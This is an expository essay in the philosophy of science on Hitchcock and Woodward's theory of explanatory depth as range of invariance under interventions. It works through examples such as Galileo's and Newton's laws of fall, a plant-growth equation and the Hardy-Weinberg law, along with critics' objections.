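# Hitchcock and Woodward's account of explanatory depth as range of invariance

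## Explanation as answering what-if questions

Explanatory depth is a measure of how good an explanation is, provided it explains anything at all. Philosophers had written a great deal about explanation but very little about what makes one explanation deeper than another when Christopher Hitchcock and James Woodward, philosophers of science at the California Institute of Technology, proposed an account in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (2003). The paper starts from an intuitive contrast between a deep explanation, such as Newton's of the tides, and a shallow one, such as "The salt dissolved because it was placed in water." Hitchcock and Woodward propose that an explanation is deeper when the generalization behind it would continue to hold under a wider range of interventions on the system, so that it answers more questions about how the system would have behaved had things been different.

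Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth is based on their account of explanation, which they developed in a companion paper, *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I* (Woodward and Hitchcock 2003). The paper grew out of a talk Woodward gave in 1997, with Hitchcock as one of the commentators. They argued against the view, dominant for most of the later twentieth century, that every successful explanation appeals to a law of nature. The best-known version of this view is Carl Hempel's deductive-nomological model, which holds that to explain a fact is to deduce it from laws together with the particular circumstances.

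### The form of an explanation

Hitchcock and Woodward write every explanation in one canonical form:

X1 = x1, ..., Xn = xn
Y = g(X1, ..., Xn)
therefore Y = y = g(x1, ..., xn)

The first line gives the actual values of the explanans variables, which are the variables the explanation cites. The second is the explanatory generalization, which relates those variables to Y. The third is the explanandum, the fact that Y has the value y. A variable can be any property that takes more than one value, such as an object's mass, its electric charge, or whether it is a raven.

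Their running example is a homely one. Suppose the height Y of a particular plant depends on the water X1 and the fertilizer X2 it receives:

Y = a1X1 + a2X2 + U

where U stands for unknown sources of error. Say, with invented numbers, that a1 is 2 centimetres per litre. Then the equation implies that two more litres of water would have made the plant about 4 centimetres taller. If that is right, and similar predictions come out right for other amounts, the equation explains why the plant is as tall as it is. It does not explain much, and nobody would call it a law of nature.

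An explanation must meet two constraints. The values in it must be at least approximately true of the system. The generalization must also be invariant under testing interventions, meaning that for some changes to the explanans variables, it correctly predicts the different value Y would take. The account depends mostly on this second constraint, and in particular on what "intervention" means.

### What counts as an intervention

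The idea that a cause is something one can change in order to change something else is older than Hitchcock and Woodward's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* traces it through R. G. Collingwood, Douglas Gasking and G. H. von Wright. But some ways of changing a supposed cause don't show whether it produces the effect.

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, imagines a region where changes in air pressure are the only cause of storms and also the only cause of the reading on a certain barometer. The reading and the storms are therefore correlated, and in one legitimate sense it is true that a storm would occur if the reading were falling. But the reading does not explain the storm. If someone tests this by lowering the air pressure to change the reading, a storm will follow, and they will have learned nothing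 about the barometer. A better test is to let a random number generator choose "high" or "low", move the dial there and nail it in place. After enough repetitions, the correlation between dial and storm disappears.

Nailing the dial is an intervention. Lowering the pressure is not, at least not an intervention on the reading with respect to storms. Woodward's definition takes a process I that changes X in some individual system, and a generalization G that relates X to Y. It then sets four conditions:

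1. I changes the value of X from what it would otherwise have been, and the whole of this change is due to I.
2. According to G, the change in X changes the value of Y.
3. I changes Y, if at all, only through X. It does not act on Y directly or by way of Y's other causes, except for causes that lie on the path from I through X to Y. It also leaves intact the causal relations between Y and its other causes. Anything that causes I must likewise reach Y only through X.
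4. I has no correlation with other causes of Y, with the same exception for those on the path.

A drug trial illustrates the third and fourth conditions. Let X be treatment and Y recovery. If patients learn which group they are in, and hope contributes to their recovery, then the assignment affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug, which violates condition 3. If the healthier patients happen to be assigned to the treatment group, condition 4 fails. A drug that works by killing a bacterium violates neither condition, even though the bacterium's death also causes recovery, because that death lies on the path from drug to recovery.

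Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, defined interventions without condition 2. The 2003 account makes it a separate notion, the testing intervention, which is an intervention on X for which the generalization predicts a changed value of Y. Woodward's example of an accidental generalization shows why this is needed. Suppose all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes. Adding another dime leaves the generalization true but doesn't test it. Adding a penny does test it, because the generalization would stay true only if being in the pocket turned the penny into a dime, and the penny stays a penny. The generalization would also have survived a change in the position of Mars, but so would nearly any truth, so stability of that kind is not enough to make a generalization explanatory.

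An intervention can be a natural process with the right causal history, so it doesn't require a human experimenter. It can also be a change that nobody could carry out in practice. Woodward even allows physically impossible interventions, but he requires that the change make sense. There is no coherent idea of changing a raven into a trout or a kitten, so no one can intervene on a variable whose values are those three animals.

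Some dependence seems to fall outside the definition. The stability of planetary orbits depends mathematically on the number of dimensions of space-time. A derivation may well show what would happen with five, but it is implausible to speak of intervening on that number. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest that such derivations give non-causal explanations, and they confine their own account to causal ones. Saatsi and Pexton (2013) argue for keeping the what-if questions but dropping the demand that the answers be causal when the thing to be explained is a regularity.

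The definition is also circular, as Woodward admits. Nearly every clause uses causal language, so it cannot define causation in non-causal terms. He replies that the circle is not vicious, because the causal facts the definition takes for granted are different from the one being tested. To establish that nailing the dial is an intervention, one has to know what the nail does to the dial and that the random number generator has no connection with the air pressure. One can do this without knowing whether barometer readings cause storms, which the words "if at all" in condition 3 leave open.

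This seems right as a defence of experiments, but an anonymous referee objected that Woodward was confusing a good way of finding out whether X causes Y with what it is for X to cause Y. Woodward answered that nobody has a separate, non-trivial account of the latter, and that for X to cause Y just is for Y to change under an appropriate intervention on X. This will not satisfy philosophers who want to know what makes such what-if claims true, perhaps powers or laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports the response that ordinary science can explain this. Newton's theory of gravitation, for example, explains why a bottle would fall if someone dropped it, and no further metaphysical explanation is needed. The dispute matters little for the theory of depth, because comparing two generalizations requires knowing which changes each would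 survive, and one can know that without a theory of what causation ultimately is.

### A charged wire and a man on the pill

Woodward's standard example of a successful explanation comes from textbook physics. Why does the electric field near a long, straight, evenly charged wire have the strength it does? Cut the wire into short segments of length dx, each carrying a charge λdx, where λ is the charge per unit length. By Coulomb's law, a segment at distance s from some point contributes to the field there an amount

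dE = (1/4πε0)(λdx/s²)

where ε0 is a constant of nature. If the point lies at a perpendicular distance r from the wire, and x measures position along the wire from the nearest spot, then s² = r² + x². The parts of the contributions that run parallel to the wire cancel in pairs. A fraction r/s of each contribution points straight outward, and summing these over the whole wire gives

E = λ/(2πε0r)

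So far this is a deduction from a law, as Hempel's account requires, but it also shows how E would change under other conditions. Doubling the charge density would double the field, and doubling the distance from the wire would halve it. Coulomb's law, with the same method of cutting up and summing, also shows what the field would have been if someone had bent the wire into a circle, coiled it into a solenoid or replaced it with two charged plates. Outside a uniformly charged sphere with total charge Q, it would be Q/(4πε0r²), which falls off with the square of the distance. These results answer what-if questions about what Y would have been if X had been set differently. They also show that the field depends on the conductor's shape but not on whether it is copper or iron, or on who built it.

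The bare statement that the wire's charge density caused the field is true. Hitchcock and Woodward grant that it answers one what-if question, because it implies that without that charge density, the field would not have had that intensity. But nobody could use it to work out the field at half the density.

A derivation can also fail to answer any what-if question. In the philosopher Wesley Salmon's classic example, all men who take birth control pills regularly fail to get pregnant, Mr. Jones is a man who takes them regularly, and therefore Mr. Jones fails to get pregnant. The argument is valid, its premises may well be true, and if the first premise is a law, the argument counts as an explanation by Hempel's standard. But it doesn't explain why Jones fails to get pregnant, because he would still not get pregnant if he stopped taking the pills.

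The problem with the generalization depends on how one reads it. If it concerns only men who take the pills, it is true, but it implies nothing about what would happen if one of them stopped, so there is no intervention under which it could continue to hold. If it means that taking the pills determines whether a man gets pregnant, it is false. Woodward compares this case with that of Ms. Jones, who is fertile, has regular intercourse and takes the pills. According to the generalization that applies to her, women in her condition who take the pills do not get pregnant, and those who do not take them do. Taking away her pills would, or at least might, change the outcome, so this is an explanation, though a crude one.

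### A threshold, with degrees above it

On this account, a generalization explains only if it is invariant under at least some testing interventions. The generalizations about the barometer, the dimes and Mr. Jones's pills are invariant under none, so they explain nothing. Generalizations that meet this threshold explain more deeply the wider the range of changes under which they hold. According to Hooke's law, the force a spring exerts is proportional to how far it has been stretched. This holds for moderate stretches but fails once the spring breaks. Newton's law of gravitation explains more deeply because it holds over a far larger range of masses and distances, though it too fails where the effects of general relativity become important. The plant equation only just meets the threshold. A theory of the physiology of plant growth would presumably explain more deeply, but the equation would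 still be an explanation.

The traditional scheme does not allow for this. It sorts true generalizations into laws, which explain, and accidents, which do not, and it gets cases wrong in both directions. No material object can be accelerated from below the speed of light to above it. That is a law if anything is, but it does not describe how changing one thing would change another, so on Woodward's view it cannot explain why a particular particle is moving slower than light. A defender of laws could reply that the limit is exactly what explains it, though the verdict on Mr. Jones is much harder to resist. Conversely, the plant equation and Hooke's law explain, but neither is a plausible candidate for a fundamental law. Woodward, in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, holds that this is normal in biology, where explanatory generalizations must be invariant but need not meet most of the other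 standard tests for lawhood.

One of those tests is that a law has no exceptions. Few generalizations outside physics would pass it. Mendel's law of segregation gives each gene of a pair an even chance of ending up in a given sperm or egg cell, but an allele in house mice that causes taillessness violates it. Geneticists still use the law where it works. They are entitled to do so on the canonical form, because the generalization only has to hold of the system they are explaining, under some changes to that system. Similarly, the plant equation can explain one plant's height even if other plants do not obey it, including one that got exactly the same water and fertilizer and grew to a different height.

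Writing a law's exceptions into it can satisfy the old requirement that laws have no exceptions, but it does not make the law explain any better. Suppose general relativity fails only below the Planck length, the minute scale at which physicists expect quantum effects to disturb gravity. Then "above the Planck length, the field equations hold" has no exceptions, but Woodward concludes that it explains the bending of starlight by the sun no better than the field equations do by themselves. The added clause implies that the equations fail at smaller scales, but no one could use it to calculate what happens there instead. A theory that covered both scales would be an advance because it would answer new what-if questions. Explaining also does not require knowing where the exceptions begin. Nineteenth-century physicists explained many phenomena with Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism while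 having no idea, or the wrong idea, of where those equations break down. They needed to know only that the phenomena they were explaining lay within the range where the equations hold.

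## A wider range of changes to the explaining variables

Hitchcock and Woodward list seven ways in which one generalization can be more invariant than another. Five concern changes to the variables in the generalization, such as the plant's water and fertilizer. The other two concern background conditions, meaning anything that could change but does not appear in the generalization.

The plant equation, Y = a1X1 + a2X2 + U, has a narrow range of invariance. Woodward expects it to hold only for modest changes in water and fertilizer. With an invented figure of 2 centimetres of growth per litre of water, the equation implies that another 500 litres would make the plant ten metres taller, which is obviously false. He also warns that real plants may not follow a linear equation even within a modest range.

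### Accuracy and range

A generalization can improve on another without holding under any new interventions, simply by being more accurate under the old ones. Hitchcock and Woodward illustrate this with Galileo's law of free fall, which relates the height h of a drop in metres to the time t it takes in seconds:

h = 4.9t²

The 4.9 is half the acceleration due to gravity, which varies a little from place to place. At the North Pole a better figure is 4.916. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped there from 100 metres lands after about 4.510 seconds, whereas using 4.9 gives 4.518 seconds.

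A generalization can also hold throughout its rival's range and beyond it. Hitchcock and Woodward's example is Newtonian mechanics and special relativity. Suppose a block of metal stops a fast particle, and all the particle's energy of motion turns into heat. According to Newtonian mechanics, the heat is ½mv², where m is the particle's mass and v its speed. According to special relativity, it is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). The Newtonian figure is less than 1 percent too low at a tenth of the speed of light, 19 percent too low at half the speed of light, and 69 percent too low at nine tenths. The relativistic formula holds under every intervention on the speed that the Newtonian one does, and under others where the Newtonian one fails. Where this subset test applies, there is little room for dispute about which range is wider.

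It is less clear that the more accurate value for gravity makes an explanation deeper. Hitchcock and Woodward themselves allow that it might be natural to treat accuracy as a separate virtue and reserve the term "invariance" for cases like relativity. But they add that accuracy and invariance often occur together, since relativity is also slightly more accurate than Newtonian mechanics at low speeds.

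A more accurate formula will often have a wider range as well, because the range of a generalization depends on how much error one tolerates. The Newtonian formula for the heat holds up to about 12 percent of the speed of light if an error of 1 percent is acceptable, but only up to about 1.2 percent if the limit is a hundredth of a percent. The correction to Galileo's law is different, because using 4.9 at the North Pole makes the calculated time wrong by the same 0.16 percent from every height. With the corrected figure, we can answer the same what-if questions about height a little more accurately, but we can't answer any new ones. It seems best to call this a gain in accuracy and to keep "depth" for range.

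Hitchcock and Woodward don't fully settle the matter, but a few pages later they describe a tension between accuracy and depth, which suggests that they too consider the two different. A deep theory of plant growth would show how height depends on many variables besides water and fertilizer. But when applied to a particular garden, the theory may not reproduce the plant equation exactly, and the equation may be more accurate there. Hitchcock and Woodward see the same pattern in economics. Old-fashioned institutional economics often describes firms and markets accurately but explains little, while modern industrial organization theory explains much more but ignores many details of particular firms.

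The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that this is true throughout physics. Physicists establish what she calls phenomenological laws, such as the decay rates of unstable isotopes, mainly by direct experiment. In principle these should follow from fundamental laws such as Schrödinger's equation. In practice, she argued, the derivations always leave out some influences on the system, drop small terms from infinite series, or replace equations that nobody can solve with simpler ones. The result is often less accurate than the phenomenological law. Hitchcock and Woodward do not say whether she is right about physics, but they agree that a deeper generalization can be less accurate. They conclude that depth is not one-dimensional, and they give no rule for weighing accuracy against depth. A grower forecasting this year's heights may do better with the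 plant equation, while one considering moving the plants into a greenhouse needs the theory.

This is awkward for the subset test. If one tolerates very little error, the deep theory fails in some gardens where the plant equation holds, and neither range contains the other.

### Ranges that only overlap

Hitchcock and Woodward suggest two reasons for preferring one generalization to another when their ranges overlap and the actual values lie in both. It may be more accurate in the region of overlap, or the actual values may fall more squarely within its range. Suppose a plant received 10 litres of water, and one equation holds from 1 to 10.5 litres while another holds from 6 to 15. The first range is slightly larger, but the first equation is almost useless for working out what more water would have done. It seems reasonable to prefer the second, which covers several litres on either side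 of the actual amount. If the ranges did not overlap, only one equation could hold at 10 litres, and the other could not explain the plant's height because it would not be true of this plant.

These suggestions do not cover every case. Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, compares two explanations of Kepler's law of areas, according to which the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Each explanation answers what-if questions that the other does not. One uses the whole of Newton's second law, including the exact relation between force and acceleration, and shows how the swept area would change if a sideways force acted on the planet or if more bodies joined the system. The other follows a geometrical proof by Newton, which assumes only that a force changes a body's momentum along the direction of the force. It shows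 that the areas would remain equal even if forces produced accelerations of a different size.

Neither suggestion seems to help here, since both explanations derive the law exactly and the planets lie well within the range of each. Woodward accepts that such cases will arise and writes that the subset test gives "only a partial ordering". Imbert thinks the geometrical explanation is clearly better, because it leaves out facts that make no difference to whether the areas are equal.

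### Ranges with gaps

A range can also be so scattered that the generalization doesn't explain at all. Hitchcock and Woodward make the point with what they call a "Goodmanized" version of Galileo's law, after Nelson Goodman, the philosopher who invented artificial predicates that fit all the evidence so far and go wrong elsewhere. A simple version is

h + (h − 5)(h − 10) = 4.9t²

At 5 metres and at 10 metres one of the brackets is zero, so the extra term vanishes and the altered law agrees with Galileo's. At 7 metres the extra term is 2 × (−3) = −6, so the left-hand side is 1 and t is √(1/4.9), or about 0.45 seconds. The true time is √(7/4.9), or about 1.20 seconds.

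| Height of drop | Time by Galileo's law | Time by the altered law |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 0.90 s | 1.43 s |
| 5 m | 1.01 s | 1.01 s |
| 5.1 m | 1.02 s | 0.97 s |
| 7 m | 1.20 s | 0.45 s |
| 10 m | 1.43 s | 1.43 s |
| 12 m | 1.56 s | 2.30 s |

Suppose that somebody dropped an object from 5 metres, and the question is why it took 1.01 seconds to land. The altered law gives the right time. It is even invariant under a testing intervention, because it correctly predicts that the fall would have taken 1.43 seconds from 10 metres. Adding further brackets would make it correct at as many more heights as one likes. But these successes are unimpressive because they are isolated. The altered law fails at every height between 5 metres and the next height at which it works.

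A generalization can therefore survive one testing intervention, or even many, without being explanatory. Hitchcock and Woodward conclude that the altered law is not explanatory at all, rather than just less explanatory than Galileo's law. They suggest that the natural remedy is to require that a generalization be invariant under all testing interventions that move the variables to new values within some neighbourhood of their actual values. The neighbourhood can be small, but it can't have gaps. They compare this requirement to a late theory of causation by the philosopher David Lewis, on which one event causes another only if "not-too-distant" alterations of the first would have made a difference to the second.

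A defender of the altered law could reply that it is approximately true near 5 metres, which is all the account requires. The fall time it gives is 5 percent too short at 5.1 metres but only half a percent too short at 5.01, and for any tolerated error, however small, there is some neighbourhood of 5 metres in which the law stays within that error. The reply fails if the law must also get the change in fall time right. Raising the object from 5 to 5.1 metres lengthens the fall by about a hundredth of a second, whereas the altered law implies that it shortens the fall by four hundredths. A smaller step does not help, because the predicted change still has the wrong sign. Hitchcock and Woodward apply this stricter standard in their plant example, where the height must change by approximately the predicted amount, and the neighbourhood requirement needs the same standard to exclude the altered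 law.

The requirement also fits badly with what they say about overlapping ranges. They imagine a generalization that holds when someone lowers X but rarely or never when someone raises it, and they say it may be reasonable to prefer one that holds in both directions. But if the generalization fails whenever X goes up at all, it fails somewhere in every neighbourhood of the actual value, so by the requirement it explains nothing. If a spring is stretched exactly to its breaking point, Hooke's law still gives the right force for every smaller stretch, and it would be odd to deny that it explains the force the spring is exerting. A neighbourhood on one side of the actual value is probably enough for a generalization to explain.

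The requirement adds nothing for a variable with only two values, such as whether Ms. Jones takes her pills. There are no values in between to skip, so we can only apply the older test of whether the generalization still holds under the one change available.

### How the value is set

So far the only thing that mattered about an intervention was the value it gave to X. Sometimes it also matters how X came to have that value. In Hitchcock and Woodward's plant example, watering with a high-pressure hose may damage the plant, and its height will then not be what the equation predicts. Similarly, a plant that gets hardly any water all season and then a large quantity on the last day will be much shorter than one watered steadily, even if the total amount of water is the same.

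The jet from the hose affects the plant's height by a route that does not go through the amount of water, so using the hose is arguably not an intervention on that amount. The last-day soaking looks more like an intervention under which the equation fails. Hitchcock and Woodward regard the boundary between these cases as fuzzy but think this matters little, because on either description the equation gives the wrong height for some ways of supplying the water.

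Different ways of making the same change to X should produce the same change in Y due to X alone. The overall effect on Y need not be the same, and Woodward had earlier called that sort of requirement obviously inappropriate. If someone waters the plant with liquid feed, the fertilizer increases along with the water, and the plant grows by more than 2 centimetres for each extra litre. This doesn't count against the equation, because it has a separate term for fertilizer, and the growth due to the water alone should still be 2 centimetres per litre.

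With the last-day soaking, the trouble is that "total water" is too coarse a variable. The remedy is to replace it with several finer ones. If the growing season lasts twenty weeks, let W1 be the water in the first week, W2 the water in the second, and so on:

Y = b1W1 + b2W2 + ... + b20W20 + a2X2 + U

Say, with invented numbers again, that a litre adds 3 centimetres in each of the first ten weeks, 1.1 centimetres in each of the next nine and 0.1 centimetres in the last week. One litre a week then adds 40 centimetres over the season. The original equation gives the same answer, because 2 centimetres per litre is the average of the weekly figures. But if the plant gets all 20 litres in the last week, the original equation still predicts 40 centimetres of growth from the water, while the new one predicts 2. The original equation is right only when the water is spread evenly over the season,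 or in some other way that gives the same average growth per litre.

Even the new equation treats three dry weeks in a row as no worse than three dry weeks separated by rainy ones. Hitchcock and Woodward want the revised generalization to reflect the effects of long periods without water, which would require terms that combine different weeks. Even with those terms, it would be sensitive to how the water arrives within each week. Their ideal is a generalization that is not sensitive at all to how its variables get their values.

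The same problem arises in medicine. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, describe researchers who find that high cholesterol is associated with heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. Unknown to them, total cholesterol consists of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In this invented example, each is either high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" when one is high and the other low. If a treatment produces medium cholesterol through low HDL and high LDL, the probability of heart disease is 0.8. If it does so through high HDL and low LDL, the probability is 0.1. The rate in the untreated population works out at about 0.48, so bringing someone's cholesterol to "medium" could greatly help or harm them.

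Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They point out that a randomized trial of one drug would not reveal the ambiguity. It would yield one figure for the effect of medium cholesterol, with no sign that another drug that produced the same total cholesterol would have yielded a very different figure. A generalization that treats LDL and HDL as separate variables removes the ambiguity.

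However, splitting a variable does not always widen the range. In a variation on the example, the probability of heart disease is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.8 depending on whether total cholesterol is low, medium or high, whatever the mixture. The coarse generalization about heart disease then holds however someone sets the total, so splitting the total does not widen the range. Another disease in the example depends only on HDL, so explaining it would still require the split. Whether a variable is too coarse therefore depends on what one is trying to explain. This at least partly answers the complaint, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the account always favours explanations at the lowest level of detail.

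## Changes in background conditions

The plant equation has no variable for light, and it would be badly wrong in a dark shed. Light is a background condition for this equation, and the last two entries on Hitchcock and Woodward's list concern such conditions. One generalization may be less sensitive than another to changes in background conditions, or it may include as variables some of the conditions that the other leaves out.

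It seems plausible that a generalization less sensitive to changes in background conditions explains more deeply. But like any other truth, the generalization about the dimes in Clinton's pocket would survive countless such changes, such as a change in the price of tea in China. If this kind of stability cannot make a generalization explanatory, it is puzzling that more of it should make an explanation deeper.

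The puzzle remains even if we set aside irrelevant conditions like the price of tea. Air pressure is highly relevant to storms, and the generalization relating barometer readings to storms does not mention it. But that generalization still holds when air pressure changes, because the readings and the storms both depend on the pressure, and it fails only when someone moves the barometer's dial.

Hitchcock and Woodward's solution is to attribute sensitivity to omitted variables. A generalization fails when some background condition changes because it leaves out a variable on which the outcome depends, while a rival holds under the same change because it includes that variable. They claim that all interesting cases of lower sensitivity are of this kind. On their account, the rival is deeper because it shows more of what the outcome depends on, and they call this "perhaps, the most fundamental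 way" in which one explanation can be deeper than another.

### Galileo and Newton

Hitchcock and Woodward's main example is free fall. By Galileo's law, h = 4.9t², an object dropped from 20 metres lands after about 2.0 seconds, ignoring air resistance. On Mars the same drop takes about 3.3 seconds. Galileo's law has no variable for the planet, so it gives 2.0 seconds there too.

Newton's second law and his law of gravitation together imply that a falling object at distance r from the centre of a planet accelerates at GM/r², where M is the planet's mass and G is a constant of nature. If the drop is short compared with the planet's radius R, the time it takes is

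t = √(2hR²/GM)

Mars has about 10.7 percent of the earth's mass and 53 percent of its radius. With these values in the formula, the fall takes about 1.62 times as long as on earth, which gives the 3.3 seconds.

For a long drop, gravity grows noticeably stronger on the way down. An object that starts at distance r = R + h from the centre reaches the ground after

t = √(r³/2GM) × [arccos √(R/r) + √((R/r)(1 − R/r))]

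If the body starts one earth radius above the ground, then R/r is ½, the bracket comes to about 1.285, and the fall takes about 35 minutes. Galileo's law gives 19 minutes because it uses the surface strength of gravity for the whole fall, although gravity is only a quarter as strong at the start.

| Drop | Time by Galileo's law | Time by Newton's laws |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m on earth | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
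| 20 m on Mars | 2.0 s | 3.3 s |
| 20 m, earth's mass doubled | 2.0 s | 1.4 s |
| 20 m, earth's radius doubled, same mass | 2.0 s | 4.0 s |
| One earth radius, on earth | 19 min | 35 min |

Height is a variable in Galileo's law, so the very long drop is an intervention on that variable that takes it outside the law's range. Here Newton improves on Galileo in the same way that relativity improves on Newton. The planet's mass and radius, by contrast, are variables in Newton's formula but background conditions for Galileo's law, so doubling the earth's mass would be a background change for Galileo's law.

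Restricting Galileo's law to bodies with the earth's mass and radius would not help. It would remove the exception for Mars, but, as with the clause about the Planck length, the restricted law would imply nothing about what happens when the mass or radius changes.

A better repair is to write the law as h = ½gt² and let g, the acceleration due to gravity, vary from place to place. With g set to 3.7 metres per second squared, the law gives the right time on Mars. For short drops it holds whatever the planet's mass and radius, although neither appears in it, because they affect the fall only through g. This fits Hitchcock and Woodward's solution, since including another variable on which the time depends makes the law less sensitive. But the repaired law also shows that a generalization can be insensitive to a condition without showing how the outcome depends on it. No one could use h = ½gt²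 alone to work out how doubling the earth's mass would change the time of fall.

### Genotype frequencies and a car's throttle

Hitchcock and Woodward's second example is the Hardy-Weinberg law of population genetics. It relates genotype frequencies in one generation to the frequencies of alleles (variants of a gene) in the previous generation. If allele A has frequency p and allele a has frequency q, the law gives p² for the genotype AA, 2pq for Aa and q² for aa. If q is 0.3, these frequencies are 49, 42 and 9 percent.

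The law holds only if nobody migrates into or out of the population, no mutations occur, mating is random, each allele has an even chance of being passed on, and no genotype has an advantage in survival or reproduction. Population geneticists can turn these assumptions into variables. Suppose a proportion s of the aa individuals die before adulthood. The frequency of aa among the adults is then

q²(1 − s)/(1 − sq²)

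If s is zero, this is the Hardy-Weinberg figure of 9 percent. If s is one half, it is 4.7 percent, while the original law still gives 9 percent. The new equation still assumes no migration or mutation, and accounting for either requires another term.

Some conditions are much harder to include. The economist Trygve Haavelmo gave an example in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). One could find a very accurate relation between a car's throttle position and its top speed by testing the car on a flat, dry road. The relation would be good enough for driving at a chosen speed, but it wouldn't explain how the car works, and it could stop holding as soon as any part of the engine changed. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy.

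By Hitchcock and Woodward's reasoning, the throttle relation is fragile because it omits variables such as the slope of the road and the condition of the engine. Slope would be easy to add, but the engine has hundreds of parts that can wear out or fail. A generalization that covered them all would be a theory of how engines work rather than a relation between throttle and speed with a few extra terms.

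### Whether inclusion accounts for every case

The first half of Hitchcock and Woodward's solution is nearly true by definition. Suppose Y = g(X) holds but fails when someone changes a background condition without changing X. Then Y must have changed, so Y depends on that condition, which the equation left out.

The other half is less secure, because a generalization can hold under many background conditions without including many variables. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) give a medical example in *Stability, breadth and guidance*. Pregnancy sometimes causes a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs, but only by causing thrombosis, the formation of a blood clot. Smoking and birth control pills can also cause thrombosis. So "Thrombosis causes pulmonary embolisms" holds in every circumstance in which "Pregnancy causes pulmonary embolisms" does, and in others as well.

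Blanchard and colleagues call this kind of stability breadth. They distinguish it from guidance, which means making explicit the conditions under which a relation holds. "LDL causes heart disease" is more guiding than "Cholesterol causes heart disease", but they don't consider it broader, because LDL is involved whenever cholesterol causes heart disease. They argue that Hitchcock and Woodward's account can accommodate guidance but not breadth. Citing Jane's pregnancy to explain her embolism answers the question of what would have happened had she not been pregnant, and citing her thrombosis answers the corresponding question about thrombosis. Neither explanation answers more what-if questions than the other, so neither is deeper on Hitchcock and Woodward's account.

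Hitchcock and Woodward could reply that embolisms depend on thrombosis, which the claim about pregnancy leaves out. But the claim about thrombosis leaves out pregnancy, so it replaces one variable with another without adding any. An explanation that cited the whole chain would be deeper than either claim, but this does not help to rank the two. Hitchcock and Woodward's solution seems right when the deeper generalization keeps all the variables of the shallower one and adds more, as Newton's formula keeps height and adds mass and radius. It does not cover cases where the two generalizations use different variables.

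Another of Blanchard and colleagues' examples of breadth, which Woodward borrowed from the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler, is less damaging. A gene makes people take risks, and Mary, who has it, goes bungee jumping. "The gene causes risk-taking" holds in more circumstances than "The gene causes bungee jumping", which holds only if Mary can afford bungee jumping and lives near somewhere that offers it. But the broader claim explains why Mary took a risk, not why she went bungee jumping, and Hitchcock and Woodward compare only generalizations meant to explain the same outcome.

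Guidance also differs from depth in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, although Blanchard and colleagues equate the two. They count "In circumstances B, the gene causes bungee jumping" as more guiding than the unrestricted claim, where B stands for conditions such as having the equipment available. But Hitchcock and Woodward do not consider Galileo's law improved by the same kind of restriction, to bodies like the earth. The restriction to B is useful because it lets people know when not to rely on the claim. To explain more deeply, the claim would also have to show what the gene does when B does not hold.

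Sometimes the best anyone can do is warn that a claim may not hold under other background conditions. Blanchard and colleagues imagine a treatment that usually cures patients with one variant of a gene. Among patients with another variant, it cures some and harms others, depending on details too intricate to describe in a usable way, so doctors can't include the missing variable in their claims about the treatment. A doctor who wants to avoid harm will prefer the claim restricted to the first group. A doctor who wants as many recoveries as possible may prefer the unrestricted claim, because it also covers the recoveries in the second group.

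### Stability as a virtue in its own right

Woodward later treats stability under background changes as a virtue of causal claims in its own right. In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006), he calls a causal claim sensitive if it is true in the actual circumstances but would not hold if they were somewhat different. He distinguishes sensitivity from invariance, which concerns interventions on the cause itself.

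One of Woodward's examples comes from David Lewis, who imagined writing a strong letter of recommendation. The letter gets someone a job, the candidate who would otherwise have got it moves somewhere else, and so on. As a result, people who would never have met marry and have children, who eventually die. Without the letter, these children would not have existed and so would not have died. On the theory Lewis held at the time, the letter therefore caused their deaths. Woodward reports that every audience to which he presented this claim laughed.

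Woodward argues that the connection between the letter and the descendant's death could have been broken more easily than the connection between a shot through the heart at close range and the victim's death. If a great-grandfather had left a bar a little earlier, the letter would not have led to that descendant's death, whereas the shot would have killed its victim in almost any ordinary circumstances. He adds that people care mainly about whether the cause would still have produced the effect in other circumstances, and much less about whether the effect would still have been absent without the cause. The descendant never exists in most circumstances where Lewis doesn't write the letter, but this does little to make the causal claim seem normal.

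Some background changes matter more than others for these judgments. A steel barrier would stop a thrown rock from breaking a bottle, but few people would therefore call the connection between throw and breakage fragile. Economists worry if a generalization about consumers fails when relative costs change or consumers get new information, but not if it would fail after brain surgery on the consumers. Woodward accepts that such judgments depend partly on people's interests, but whether a claim would still hold under a specified change does not depend on them.

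All of this is consistent with the 2003 solution. Woodward grants that a claim that included all the relevant conditions and described their effects precisely would be highly insensitive. A being that knew every law of nature and every fact about the initial state of the universe, and could calculate without limit, would have little use for the notion of sensitivity. People have to work with incomplete claims, so it helps them to know how far they can trust each one.

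However, including a missing variable does not eliminate differences in stability. Woodward discusses a case from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, in which people mistreat red-haired children, which lowers the children's IQ. Genes for red hair then lower IQ, in the sense that a child without them would have had a higher one. Woodward contrasts these genes with a mutation that leaves people with an abnormally small cortex and a severe intellectual disability. Treating red-haired children well would break the connection between their genes and their IQ, but it is very unlikely that any change in the social environment would do this for the mutation.

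Suppose someone writes an equation for IQ that includes mistreatment as a variable. The equation may hold however people treat the children, but it will still imply that the genes for red hair affect IQ only where people mistreat children who have them. Anyone who wants to help the children needs to know this. The dependence on treatment that made the simpler claim unstable now appears in the equation as what statisticians would call an interaction between genes and treatment.

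### Experiments on stable and unstable causes

Psychologists have tested whether people care about stability in this sense. A causal claim that holds only in some circumstances often describes a weaker effect on average, so a test has to separate stability from average strength. Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo (2018) did this in *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* by keeping the average effect the same for stable and unstable relationships.

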